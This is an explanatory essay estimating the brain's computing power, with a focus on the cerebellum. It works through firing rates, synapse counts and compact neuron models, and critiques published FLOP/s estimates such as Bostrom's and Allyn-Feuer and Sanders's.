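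Lennie's result is for the cortex, and the cerebellum's cells behave differently. Purkinje cells fire all the time, even in an animal at rest, and in awake mammals they commonly reach about 50 spikes per second, some 300 times Lennie's average. Granule cells are much quieter, at least in anaesthetised rats, in which Paul Chadderton, Troy Margrie and Michael Häusser recorded from individual cells in 2004. They found about 0.5 spikes per second without stimulation, and short, fast bursts in response to touch.

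Neuroscientists disagree about how many granule cells are active at once. David Marr and James Albus, who published the classic theories of the cerebellum around 1970, expected only a small fraction to be active at any moment, because patterns that share few active cells are easier to tell apart. The low rates in anaesthetised rats fitted this expectation, but later experiments on awake animals fitted it less well. In 2017 Andrea Giovannucci and colleagues used a microscope to follow granule cells in mice learning to blink in response to a signal. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the cells they monitored had become active around the time of the learned blink.

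A compute estimate needs the average firing rate of all granule cells during ordinary behaviour, and neither kind of evidence gives it. Anaesthesia suppresses activity, so the rats' rates may be too low. The mouse experiment detected the calcium that enters a cell when it fires, a slow signal that does not reliably show individual spikes. Two-thirds of the cells could each fire once or twice in response to a blink and still have a low average rate over a minute.

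### The cerebellum's share under four units

An estimate can assign operations to each neuron at every time-step, to each synapse at every time-step, to each spike through a synapse, or in proportion to the energy used. The cerebellum's share of the brain's total differs greatly among these methods.

With time-steps of one millisecond, the first two calculations only require multiplying the counts by 1,000. The cerebellum's 69 billion neurons need 6.9 × 10¹³ updates per second, and the 17 billion neurons in the rest of the brain need 1.7 × 10¹³. The cerebellum's 7 × 10¹² synapses need 7 × 10¹⁵ updates per second. If the whole brain has 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the range from AI Impacts, the synapses outside the cerebellum need 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

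Counting spikes through synapses is harder, because the number of spikes at a synapse depends on how often the sending cell fires. A Purkinje cell's 50 spikes per second say nothing about traffic at the 200,000 or so synapses on its dendrites, where the senders are granule cells. The Purkinje rate applies to the synapses that the cell makes on others, of which there are about 1,000. The main groups of synapses in the cerebellum have to be counted separately:

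- Granule cells to Purkinje cells: 6.7 × 10¹² synapses × 0.5 spikes per second = 3.4 × 10¹² per second.
- Purkinje cells to their targets: 3 × 10¹⁰ synapses × 50 = 1.5 × 10¹² per second.
- Mossy fibres to granule cells: 3 × 10¹¹ synapses × 10 = 3 × 10¹² per second.

The rate of 10 spikes per second for mossy fibres is an assumption, since they carry many kinds of signal at very different rates. The three groups add up to about 8 × 10¹² spikes through synapses per second. Purkinje outputs make up less than half a percent of the cerebellum's synapses but account for almost a fifth of this total. If granule cells averaged 5 spikes per second instead of 0.5, the total would be about 3.8 × 10¹³.

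The table combines these two totals with Lennie's two rates for the cortex, which it applies to all synapses outside the cerebellum. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the table uses Carlsmith's estimate that the cerebellum consumes less than 10% of that. He infers this from the cerebellum's weight and from evidence that a gram of cerebellar cortex uses less energy than a gram of cerebral cortex.

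| What the estimate counts | Cerebellum | Rest of the brain | Cerebellum's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per time-step (updates per second) | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 80% |
| Synapses per time-step (updates per second) | 0.07 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4% |
| Spikes through synapses: granule cells at 0.5 per second, rest of brain at 0.94 | 0.8 × 10¹³ | 16 × 10¹³ | 5% |
| Spikes through synapses: granule cells at 0.5, rest of brain at 0.16 | 0.8 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 22% |
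| Spikes through synapses: granule cells at 5, rest of brain at 0.94 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 16 × 10¹³ | 19% |
| Spikes through synapses: granule cells at 5, rest of brain at 0.16 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 58% |
| Energy | under 2 watts | over 18 watts | under 10% |

The first two rows differ widely, even though both come from counts that are accurate to within a factor of about two. But the cerebellum's share of spikes could be 5% or 58%, depending on two firing rates that nobody has measured well across whole populations of cells. Resolving the dispute over granule cells would therefore improve this calculation more than any refinement of the neuron count would.

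Energy is the only unit in the table that doesn't require deciding which events in the brain count as computation. Carlsmith considers energy use suggestive evidence, because it would be odd if the part of a computer that did nearly all the work used only a small part of the power. But he also points out that a process that uses very little of a cell's energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate. The cerebellum's low share of the brain's energy therefore makes it unlikely that the cerebellum does most of the brain's computing, but doesn't determine how many FLOP a model of it would take.

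Carlsmith's formula mixes two of these units, counting operations per time-step for neurons and per spike for synapses. The cerebellum's share of his total therefore depends on which part is larger. Suppose each of the 86 billion neurons needs 10,000 FLOP/s, his middle figure, and spikes follow the table's row with 0.5 for granule cells and 0.16 elsewhere. At 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse, firing decisions make up most of the total, and the cerebellum accounts for 78% of it. At 100 FLOP per spike, synaptic transmission makes up most of the total, and the cerebellum's share falls to 33%.

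Recalculating every neuron at every time-step may also be unnecessary. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer interval and then work out which spikes the neuron would have sent. Sarpeshkar's estimate likewise appears to count a firing decision only when a neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOP each time. With granule cells firing 0.5 times per second, this would come to about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for all of them, compared with 6.9 × 10¹⁴ at Carlsmith's middle figure. Most of the computing power that the formula assigns to the cerebellum is used to update cells that are not firing.

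### One cost and one rate for every neuron

Estimates that give every neuron the same number of synapses and the same high firing rate are most wrong about the cerebellum. In 1998, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, which gave about 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Before the factor for bits, Bostrom's inputs imply 5 × 10¹⁶ spikes through synapses per second. The totals in the table above range from 3.6 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴, so his figure is between 250 and 1,400 times too high on these counts. The error is larger for the cerebellum. His inputs imply 3.5 × 10¹⁶ spikes through synapses per second for its 69 billion neurons, more than 4,000 times the figure of 8 × 10¹² based on its own wiring and the lower granule cell rate. His inputs give these figures because they assign granule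 cells as many connections as cortical neurons, and a firing rate that hardly any cortical neuron sustains.

Ma and Guo (2025) give a much higher total in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, putting the human brain's computing power at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This is about 6,000 times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Divided equally among 86 billion neurons, it is about 73 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is 73 times the highest of Carlsmith's three figures.

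Ma and Guo base their estimate on a theory of "neural spheres", groups of simulated neurons whose cell bodies lie on the surface of a sphere and whose connections run through the inside. They chose this shape because, in their calculations, it minimised the energy used by the wiring. They propose that some spheres store information as repeating patterns of spikes while others process it, and they derive the brain's capacity from an architecture that combines the two kinds.

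The firing rates in these simulations depended heavily on the wiring. When every neuron in a sphere of ten was connected to every other in both directions, the neurons fired about 340 times a second. With one-way connections, the average was 76. When only 20% of the possible connections existed, the neurons fired a few times and then stopped. The spheres are meant to represent local groups of neurons in the cerebral cortex, but most of the brain's 86 billion neurons (the paper's figure) are granule cells, which have only four or five inputs each.

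The firing rate of a densely connected group of neurons can't be used as an average for the brain. If all 86 billion neurons fired 340 times a second, they would produce 2.9 × 10¹³ spikes per second. If granule cells fire 0.5 times a second, Purkinje cells 50 times and all other neurons at Lennie's rate of 0.16, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁰, or some 750 times less. Lennie's energy limit also rules out an average close to 340 for the cortex.

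Ma and Guo argue that their total is physically plausible. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and they calculate that a brain with the capacity they propose would be up to 79% efficient by this standard. That is hard to reconcile with a 1998 study of real cells, cited by Carlsmith, which estimated that neurons and synapses use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum for the information they handle. A result so close to the physical limit suggests instead that the assumed capacity is too high.

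An estimate should calculate operations per second separately for each type of cell, then add the results. The calculation for each type multiplies the number of cells, the number of synapses per cell, the firing rate, and the number of operations needed for each synaptic event. Using the brain's average firing rate and average synapse count instead gives the wrong total when cells with many synapses fire at different rates from cells with few, even if both averages are correct.

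### Sparse wiring on dense hardware

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that a computer performs operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives there. Some simulation programs work this way. In 2009, for instance, a team at IBM simulated a large cortical network by updating its neurons at every time-step and its synapses only when spikes arrived. But GPUs reach their advertised speeds in a different kind of calculation.

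A GPU is fastest at multiplying large grids of numbers. To model one group of neurons sending signals to another, a programmer can make a grid with a column for each sender and a row for each receiver, and write the synaptic weight in the cell where they meet. Where there is no synapse, the weight is zero. The GPU multiplies every weight by its sender's current activity and adds up each row. It normally multiplies the zeros too, although they can't affect the result.

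In the input layer of the cerebellum, nearly the whole grid would be zeros. A grid for 1,000 mossy fibres and 10,000 granule cells would have 10 million entries, but at four or five inputs per granule cell, there are only about 45,000 synapses. A GPU that worked through the full grid would do more than 200 multiplications for each synapse.

Simulating the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells is less wasteful than this if the programmer arranges the grid by location. Between a fifth and a third of the entries in a local grid would then represent an actual connection, since parallel fibres contact that fraction of the Purkinje cells they pass. The waste here comes from inactive granule cells. At 0.5 spikes per second and one-millisecond time-steps, only one granule cell in 2,000 fires in a given step, so the GPU multiplies almost all the weights by zero.

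Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and AI hardware, has used this point against the claim that one gaming GPU, an RTX 4090, could run a human-level AI. He accepts that 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second is a reasonable middle estimate for the brain, and that the GPU performs at least 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But he estimates that the local wiring of the cortex has at least roughly ten empty positions for every synapse, which turns 10¹⁴ synapses into a grid of 10¹⁵ weights. Updating that grid 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times the number of useful operations. He thinks the cerebellum would require even more computation because its connections are sparser.

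Cannell's second objection is that the speed of reading memory would limit a GPU simulating a single brain. When a GPU processes many inputs together, it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. A single brain has only one stream of experience, so the GPU would have to fetch each weight again for every use. At about one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second require reading 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² from its memory. By this estimate, it would take about 100 of them to keep up, however fast they could do arithmetic.

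Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who made the claim about the gaming GPU, replies that a program need not reproduce the brain's synapses one for one. He thinks an adult's brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of information, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The RTX 4090 could read through that much 100 times a second. His clearest example is the primary visual cortex, where hundreds of thousands of small patches must each learn separately to detect edges in their own part of the visual field, whereas an artificial vision network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

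Byrnes bases the 10 gigabytes on a comparison with language models. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model has, estimates the compressed size of the model's knowledge, and multiplies by ten. Cannell replies that the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. Answering any question from a compact representation usually requires using all of its contents, while a larger and sparser one requires using only the relevant part. The brain may have so many synapses because they reduce the work needed to answer each question.

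If Cannell is right about this trade, the brain should need fewer operations than a dense network for a similar piece of thinking. Byrnes tested the idea with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He estimated that running it forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. He compared this with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds, which takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP if the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain therefore appeared to use ten times more. Cannell recalculated with 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain and a higher FLOP count for GPT-3, and found the two roughly equal. He added that the brain learns language from far less text.

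This comparison is inconclusive because the result changes sign within Carlsmith's range for the brain, and nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 corresponds to 0.3 seconds of human thought. The hardware argument is firmer. Simulating the brain's actual wiring on GPUs would probably take many more operations than there are spikes through synapses, though chips or programs that skip multiplications by zero would remove much of the difference. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem and mentions new chip designs that try to avoid such multiplications.

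For the cerebellum, a program has to do the extra work only if it keeps the granule cells as separate units. It then needs 69 billion of them, each with a list of four or five inputs, and has to fetch those inputs from scattered places in memory. If the program only needs to produce the same output from the Purkinje cells, it could replace the granule cells with any calculation that gives the Purkinje cells equally useful signals, including a smaller and denser one that suits a GPU.

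## How much computation each kind of neuron needs

Carlsmith's formula assigns all 10¹¹ neurons the same amount of computation for their firing decisions, whether a neuron has five inputs or 200,000. The models he considers that need the least computation also treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. In a real neuron, most inputs arrive on the dendrites, where they can affect one another before they reach the cell body. If these interactions matter, neurons with large dendrites need a model that takes more computation than a point model, which is enough for neurons with hardly any dendrites.

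Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but some of their channels also open and close with the local voltage, and they can produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith cites one set of recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked 5 to 10 times as often as cell bodies. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes experiments in which certain calcium channels let a dendrite solve the "exclusive or" problem, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A point neuron can't do this, because adding a second input only pushes its total further past the threshold.

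### A deep network in place of one cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to reproduce its output. The neuron was a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a cortical neuron with long, branching dendrites. The simulation splits the dendrites into many small compartments, each with 12 ion channels. The team sent random spikes to the neuron's 1,278 synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond. They then trained networks to predict both from the preceding inputs.

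They first tried the method on a point neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer failed to fit the pyramidal cell, however deep or wide the team made them. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units. This kind of network applies the same learned filters at every time-step to a sliding window of recent activity. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the seven-layer network assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time.

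Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel that opens when a neurotransmitter arrives. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours are active. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different times can interact. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and left only a faster type, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell equally well. They also found that one hidden layer of four units was enough to model a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses. The seven layers therefore reflect NMDA synapses acting together across a whole dendritic tree.

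### Scaling one cell up to a brain

Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network costs to run. In each millisecond, its first layer multiplies 1,278 inputs over 35 time-steps by the weights of 128 units, and each of the other six layers does the same with 128 inputs:

1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × (128 × 35 × 128) = 5.7 million + 3.4 million ≈ 10⁷ multiplications

The network adds each product to a running total, so each multiplication and its addition count as 2 FLOP. Modeling one cell this way takes 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the whole brain.

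This total charges every granule cell for a pyramidal cell's dendrites. With Azevedo and colleagues' counts, 86 billion neurons at 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each come to 1.7 × 10²¹, and the cerebellum's 69 billion account for 1.4 × 10²¹ of that. But a granule cell, with its four or five inputs, has no branches where dozens of synapses could interact. At 10,000 FLOP/s each, Carlsmith's middle figure for a simple neuron model, the sum becomes:

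- Cortical neurons: 16.3 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- Granule cells: 69 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 6.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The cerebellum's share falls from 80% to about two millionths, but the total falls only by a factor of five and is still more than 300,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Almost all of the remaining total depends on whether a cortical neuron needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

### Cheaper models of the same cell

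Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training method may have missed a much smaller network that imitates the cell just as well. They tried only two kinds of network, and they released their data so that others could look for better ones.

The network's size also depends on choices unrelated to the cell. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the original network had 9.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that its accuracy had nearly levelled off at four layers. A four-layer version trained for a different simulated cell in the same paper had 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1.

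Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had already given Carlsmith a reason to expect a much lower figure. He suggested that most dendritic computation amounts to adding up a group of inputs and applying a nonlinear operation to the sum, meaning one whose output isn't proportional to its input. Because dendrites form a branching tree, there can't be more of these operations than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per nonlinear operation. A point neuron then needs 1,010 FLOP per time-step. Dividing the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, raises the total only to 1,120.

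Each extra branch in this example adds 11 FLOP. A cell with *n* inputs and as many branches would need at most 12*n* + 10 FLOP per time-step. For the simulated pyramidal cell's 1,278 inputs, that is at most about 15,000 FLOP, roughly 1,200 times less than the seven-layer network uses. The argument isn't conclusive, because spikes that travel back through the dendrites complicate the tree and the nonlinear operations might need more than 10 FLOP. One of the experts Carlsmith consulted was sceptical.

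Three years later, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with close to that much computation. Their model keeps about 20 internal values, each fading at its own learned rate. At every time-step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these values using the latest inputs, and the model calculates the probability of a spike from the updated values. The original network reprocessed a window of past activity at every step, whereas this model carries the information it needs forward in its internal values. It used about 53,000 parameters to reach the accuracy that Beniaguev's team had set as good enough.

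A second version, which first adds up neighbouring synapses in groups that stand for dendritic branches, needed 8,104 parameters, and the smallest version had 5,329. These savings depend on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and accuracy fell when the team scrambled their order. Some complexity is still needed, as accuracy dropped sharply without the hidden layer. A standard point neuron with 1,280 parameters scored 91.2% on the test of telling milliseconds with a spike from those without, compared with 99.15% for the smallest version.

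The table converts these sizes into whole-brain totals. It assumes 2 FLOP per parameter per millisecond, as in the seven-layer network, and leaves out minor operations such as those that make the internal values fade. The LSTM is an older general-purpose network with a memory, which Spieler and colleagues trained for comparison. The last column assumes 10,000 FLOP/s for each cell outside the cortex.

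| Model of the pyramidal cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | Total if all 86 billion neurons cost this | Total if only cortical neurons do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 1 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
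| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Using a better model of the same cell lowers the estimate of total computing power by a factor of more than 1,000, while estimating the computation for granule cells separately lowers it by a factor of about five.

The lowest figure could probably fall further. In the smallest version, 2,925 of the parameters are synaptic weights (45 branches with 65 synapses each), which the model only adds up. A program could add them only when spikes arrive, as it would for a point neuron, which would leave about 2,400 parameters that need computation every millisecond. That comes to about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, near the top of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

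These totals are still based on one simulated rat cell whose synapses never change. That cell has only 1,278 inputs, while the average human cortical neuron has about 8,600 synapses. With 8,600 synapses, Amodei's ceiling is about 100,000 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the cortex.

### Which spikes have to be right

Both teams judged their models by how well they predicted individual spikes to the millisecond. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, researchers before Beniaguev and colleagues had used artificial networks to reproduce a simulated neuron's average firing rate. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel did this for a pyramidal cell with a two-layer network, which explained 94% of the variation in the cell's output, compared with 82% for a single layer. Much of the gap between two layers and seven may therefore come from having to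 predict exact spike times, which is harder than reproducing an average rate.

Nobody knows how much of that precision the brain uses. Carlsmith describes a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman in which disturbing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. Random molecular events constantly shift spike times in real brains, yet people still think normally, which suggests that most exact times don't matter. There are clear exceptions, such as in barn owls, which locate sounds using spikes timed to a millisecond or better. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

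Imitating a system can also take far more computation than the system itself could usefully perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues propose an experiment that would test whether the same is true of neurons. If a pyramidal cell is equivalent to a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach one a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that matching each neuron takes a lot of computation. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

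Matching a neuron could also take more computation than the seven-layer network uses. The network imitates a simulation, and neuroscientists don't know whether such simulations include everything that matters in a living cell. They can't check directly because they can't yet record the full pattern of inputs to a neuron's dendrites in a living animal.

### The argument for 10²⁰ FLOP/s

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, relies heavily on a high estimate of the computation each neuron needs. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, list ten things that must all happen before AI can do nearly all valuable work at a cost comparable to human labor. They multiply the probabilities and get 0.4%. The lowest of the ten, 16%, is the chance of running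 an AI equivalent to one person for less than $25 an hour.

They start from an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the brain, based on work by Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith, and raise it by five orders of magnitude to 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Three of the five account for the complexity of neurons, and the main evidence for them is Beniaguev's network. The other two account for firing decisions. A neuron that fires once a second could have fired about 100 times in that second, and they argue that it must compute each time whether to fire. At $2.50 an hour for a chip that delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a human-equivalent AI would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour.

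Allyn-Feuer and Sanders misdescribe the experiment. They write that the network predicted data from cells *in vitro*, meaning living tissue in a dish, but the data came from a simulation. They say the network had "hundreds of thousands of parameters", but it had 9.2 million. They also call the pyramidal cell the most common neuron in the human brain, but cerebellar granule cells far outnumber it. The last error would inflate an estimate based on neuron counts about fivefold. It makes little difference to their estimate, which is based on synapses, because the cerebellum has few of them.

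The factor of 100 for firing decisions is hard to justify. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that Carlsmith counts computation only when neurons fire, but his formula separately includes computation for firing decisions at every time step. Multiplying the whole total by 100 also assumes that the computer repeats its work at every synapse 100 times a second, when only the firing decisions need repeating.

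The compact models remove most of the other three orders of magnitude. The two branched versions have about four and six times as many parameters as a point neuron, not 1,000 times as many. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could hardly have known this, since Spieler and colleagues published their model the same year. Replacing the factor of 1,000 with 6 and keeping the doubtful factor of 100 gives 6 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The table's figure of 2.6 × 10¹⁷, for the version with 8,104 parameters, would cost about $650 an hour at Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's price. That is 26 times their target of $25, while their estimate is at least 10,000 times the target.

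Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have another argument for complexity that the compact models don't address. A synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and they think evolution would not have produced so much machinery to store a single number. Carlsmith accepts that some of this machinery may matter to signalling, but suggests that it may also serve learning or simply keep the synapse's strength steady, which is difficult for a structure made of molecules.

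### Five inputs or 200,000

Amodei's ceiling of 12*n* + 10 FLOP per time-step allows a rough comparison of neuron types, because it depends only on *n*, the number of inputs. The table applies it with one-millisecond time-steps and the counts of cells and synapses given earlier.

| Type of neuron | Number of cells | Inputs per cell | Ceiling per cell (FLOP per ms) | Ceiling for all cells (FLOP/s) |
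|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical neuron | 16.3 billion | 8,600 | 103,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Granule cell | 69 billion | 5 | 70 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Purkinje cell | 30.5 million | 200,000 | 2.4 million | 7.3 × 10¹⁶ |

A Purkinje cell could need over 30,000 times as much computation as a granule cell. At these upper limits, all the Purkinje cells together need 15 times as much computation as all the granule cells, although they are much rarer. An estimate that assigns the same amount of computation to every neuron therefore wrongly attributes nearly all of the cerebellum's computation to granule cells.

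The low estimate for granule cells is more reliable than the others. Each cell has about five inputs, so only 32 combinations of spikes can arrive in any millisecond, which leaves little for a complicated model to capture. Even if each cell needed a million FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for a detailed point neuron, all 69 billion would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly the upper estimate for the Purkinje cells.

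Recent studies of human tissue suggest that Purkinje cells are more complex in people than in mice. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* describes computer models based on the shapes and electrical recordings of human cells. The human cells had about 7.5 times as many dendritic spines as mouse cells. In the models, human dendrites could process 51 input patterns, compared with 8 for mouse dendrites.

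*Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites* (Busch and Hansel, 2025) reports that all human Purkinje cells have several main branches, while only some mouse cells do. A Purkinje cell normally receives one climbing fibre, a powerful input from the inferior olive, but mouse cells with several main branches can receive more than one, so different parts of their dendrites can receive separate signals. A faithful model of a human Purkinje cell might therefore have to treat its main branches as partly independent units.

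This adds little to the brain's total, because there are about 530 cortical neurons for every Purkinje cell. Purkinje cells would need as much computation as the cortex only if each needed 530 times as much as a cortical neuron. Using the ceilings in the table, each needs about 23 times as much, and all of them together need 4% as much as the cortex. Even if the figure of 200,000 inputs describes a mouse cell and a human cell needs 7.5 times as much computation, Purkinje cells would together need only a third as much as the cortex.

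Similar findings about human pyramidal cells could affect the estimate far more, because the cortex has billions of them. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* applies Beniaguev's method to simulated pyramidal cells from the upper layers of the human and rat cortex. At every depth tested, the networks reproduced the human cell less accurately than the rat cell, probably because the human cell has larger, more complex dendrites and an NMDA current that rises more steeply with voltage. Lower accuracy at a fixed network size doesn't show how much larger a network the human cell would need. If a compact model of the human cell needed ten times as many parameters, the estimate of 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would rise to 2.6 × 10¹⁸, an increase about 30 times the ceiling for all the brain's Purkinje cells.

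## How the cerebellum is wired and what it can learn

Whether a program would need anything like 69 billion granule cells depends on how the cells work together, which estimates for single cells don't address. The cerebellar cortex has the same few cell types in nearly the same arrangement throughout. Since 1969, the most influential theory has been that this circuit learns to recognise patterns by changing the synapses on the Purkinje cells but not those on the granule cells. If that is right, most of the cerebellum's neurons belong to a stage that learning doesn't change, and a program might generate that stage from a formula or replace it with something smaller.

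### From mossy fibres to the deep nuclei

Mossy fibres bring the cerebellum information about muscles, joints, touch and balance, and also relay signals from the cerebral cortex. *A Theory of Cerebellar Function* (Albus, 1971) reports that most of them fire 10 to 30 times a second even when the muscles are relaxed. The rate of 10 assumed earlier is at the low end of this range. At 30, mossy fibres would deliver about 9 × 10¹² spikes per second to granule cells instead of 3 × 10¹².

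A mossy fibre swells at intervals into knobs called rosettes, and the claw-shaped dendrites of about 20 granule cells grip each one. *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex* (Marr, 1969) uses measurements from cats, in which a fibre has 20 to 30 rosettes in one fold of the cerebellum's surface and so reaches 400 to 600 granule cells there. A granule cell has four or five dendrites, each of which takes input from a single rosette.

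The parallel fibres, the axons of the granule cells, excite Purkinje cells and three kinds of inhibitory cell. Basket and stellate cells inhibit Purkinje cells, mostly those to the side of the active parallel fibres. Golgi cells inhibit granule cells, so granule cells fire less easily when many parallel fibres are active.

A Purkinje cell's climbing fibre winds around the cell's dendrites and makes many strong synapses, but fires only about twice a second in an awake animal. Each burst makes the Purkinje cell fire and then pause for 15 to 30 milliseconds.

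Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons of the deep nuclei, clusters of cells beneath the cerebellar cortex. Branches of the mossy and climbing fibres excite the same neurons, so these neurons can fire more when a Purkinje cell pauses. The deep nuclei send signals to the spinal cord through the brainstem and to the cerebral cortex through the thalamus.

| Connection | Cells that one sender reaches | Senders per receiving cell | Effect |
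|---|---|---|---|
| Mossy fibre to granule cell | 400–600 in one fold | 4 or 5 | Excites |
| Golgi cell to granule cell | 4,500 (Marr) or 100,000 (Albus) | 1 or more | Inhibits |
| Granule cell to Purkinje cell | 300–450 in early counts, 80–100 in a later one | about 200,000 | Excites |
| Basket or stellate cell to Purkinje cell | about 50 | about 40 | Inhibits |
| Climbing fibre to Purkinje cell | 1 | 1, sometimes more | Excites strongly |

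The figure of 200,000 inputs per Purkinje cell may be too low for people. Busch and Hansel reconstructed five human Purkinje cells and found 6 to 7 centimetres of dendrite on each, with nearly 7 spines per micrometre. They extrapolate to between 500,000 and 1 million inputs per cell, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 in mice. With 30.5 million Purkinje cells, that would give 1.5 to 3 × 10¹³ synapses, two to four times the 7 × 10¹² used so far. The cerebellum's share of the brain's synapses would rise from about 4% to 8–15%. However, five cells are a small sample, and the extrapolation assumes that the spines carry working synapses.

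### A fixed expansion and a trained sum

David Marr in Cambridge and James Albus at NASA independently developed much the same theory. Masao Ito, a physiologist who had helped show that Purkinje cells are inhibitory, developed related ideas in 1970.

In Marr's version, the mossy fibres active at a given moment represent a context, such as the position of the arm halfway through a reach. During practice, the cerebral cortex directs the movement, and each Purkinje cell's climbing fibre fires when that cell's output is needed. The cell learns the contexts in which this happens, and later the context alone can trigger its response.

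Contexts that call for different responses can be very similar. Granule cells reduce the overlap between them by responding to combinations of mossy fibres. Marr calculated that if two contexts have the same number of active mossy fibres and share a fraction *s* of them, they share only about *s*ᴿ of their combinations of *R* fibres. For combinations of four, contexts that share 80% of their fibres have an overlap of about 41%, and those that share half have an overlap of about 6%.

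The theory has two stages and a learning rule:

gⱼ = 1 if granule cell j has at least θ active inputs, and 0 otherwise

y = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

change in wⱼ = −η × e × gⱼ

Here θ is the granule cell's threshold, wⱼ is the strength of its synapse on the Purkinje cell, and y is the Purkinje cell's total input from parallel fibres. The climbing fibre supplies the error signal e, and η is the learning rate. The rule changes only the synapses that were active when the error arrived, and it leaves the connections from mossy fibres to granule cells fixed. In machine learning terms, the cerebellum is a fixed expansion followed by a trained weighted sum. Albus compared it to the perceptron, an early artificial neural network.

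Marr thought that climbing fibres strengthen active synapses, while Albus thought they weaken them, as in the rule above. Albus based his argument on the pause that follows a climbing fibre burst. He proposed that if parallel fibres make the Purkinje cell fire before the pause is over, the firing counts as an error and the synapses responsible weaken. Once the cell has learned to pause in that context, there are no more errors and learning stops. In 1982 Ito and his colleagues found that activating parallel fibres and climbing fibres together does weaken the parallel fibre synapses, an effect called long-term depression.

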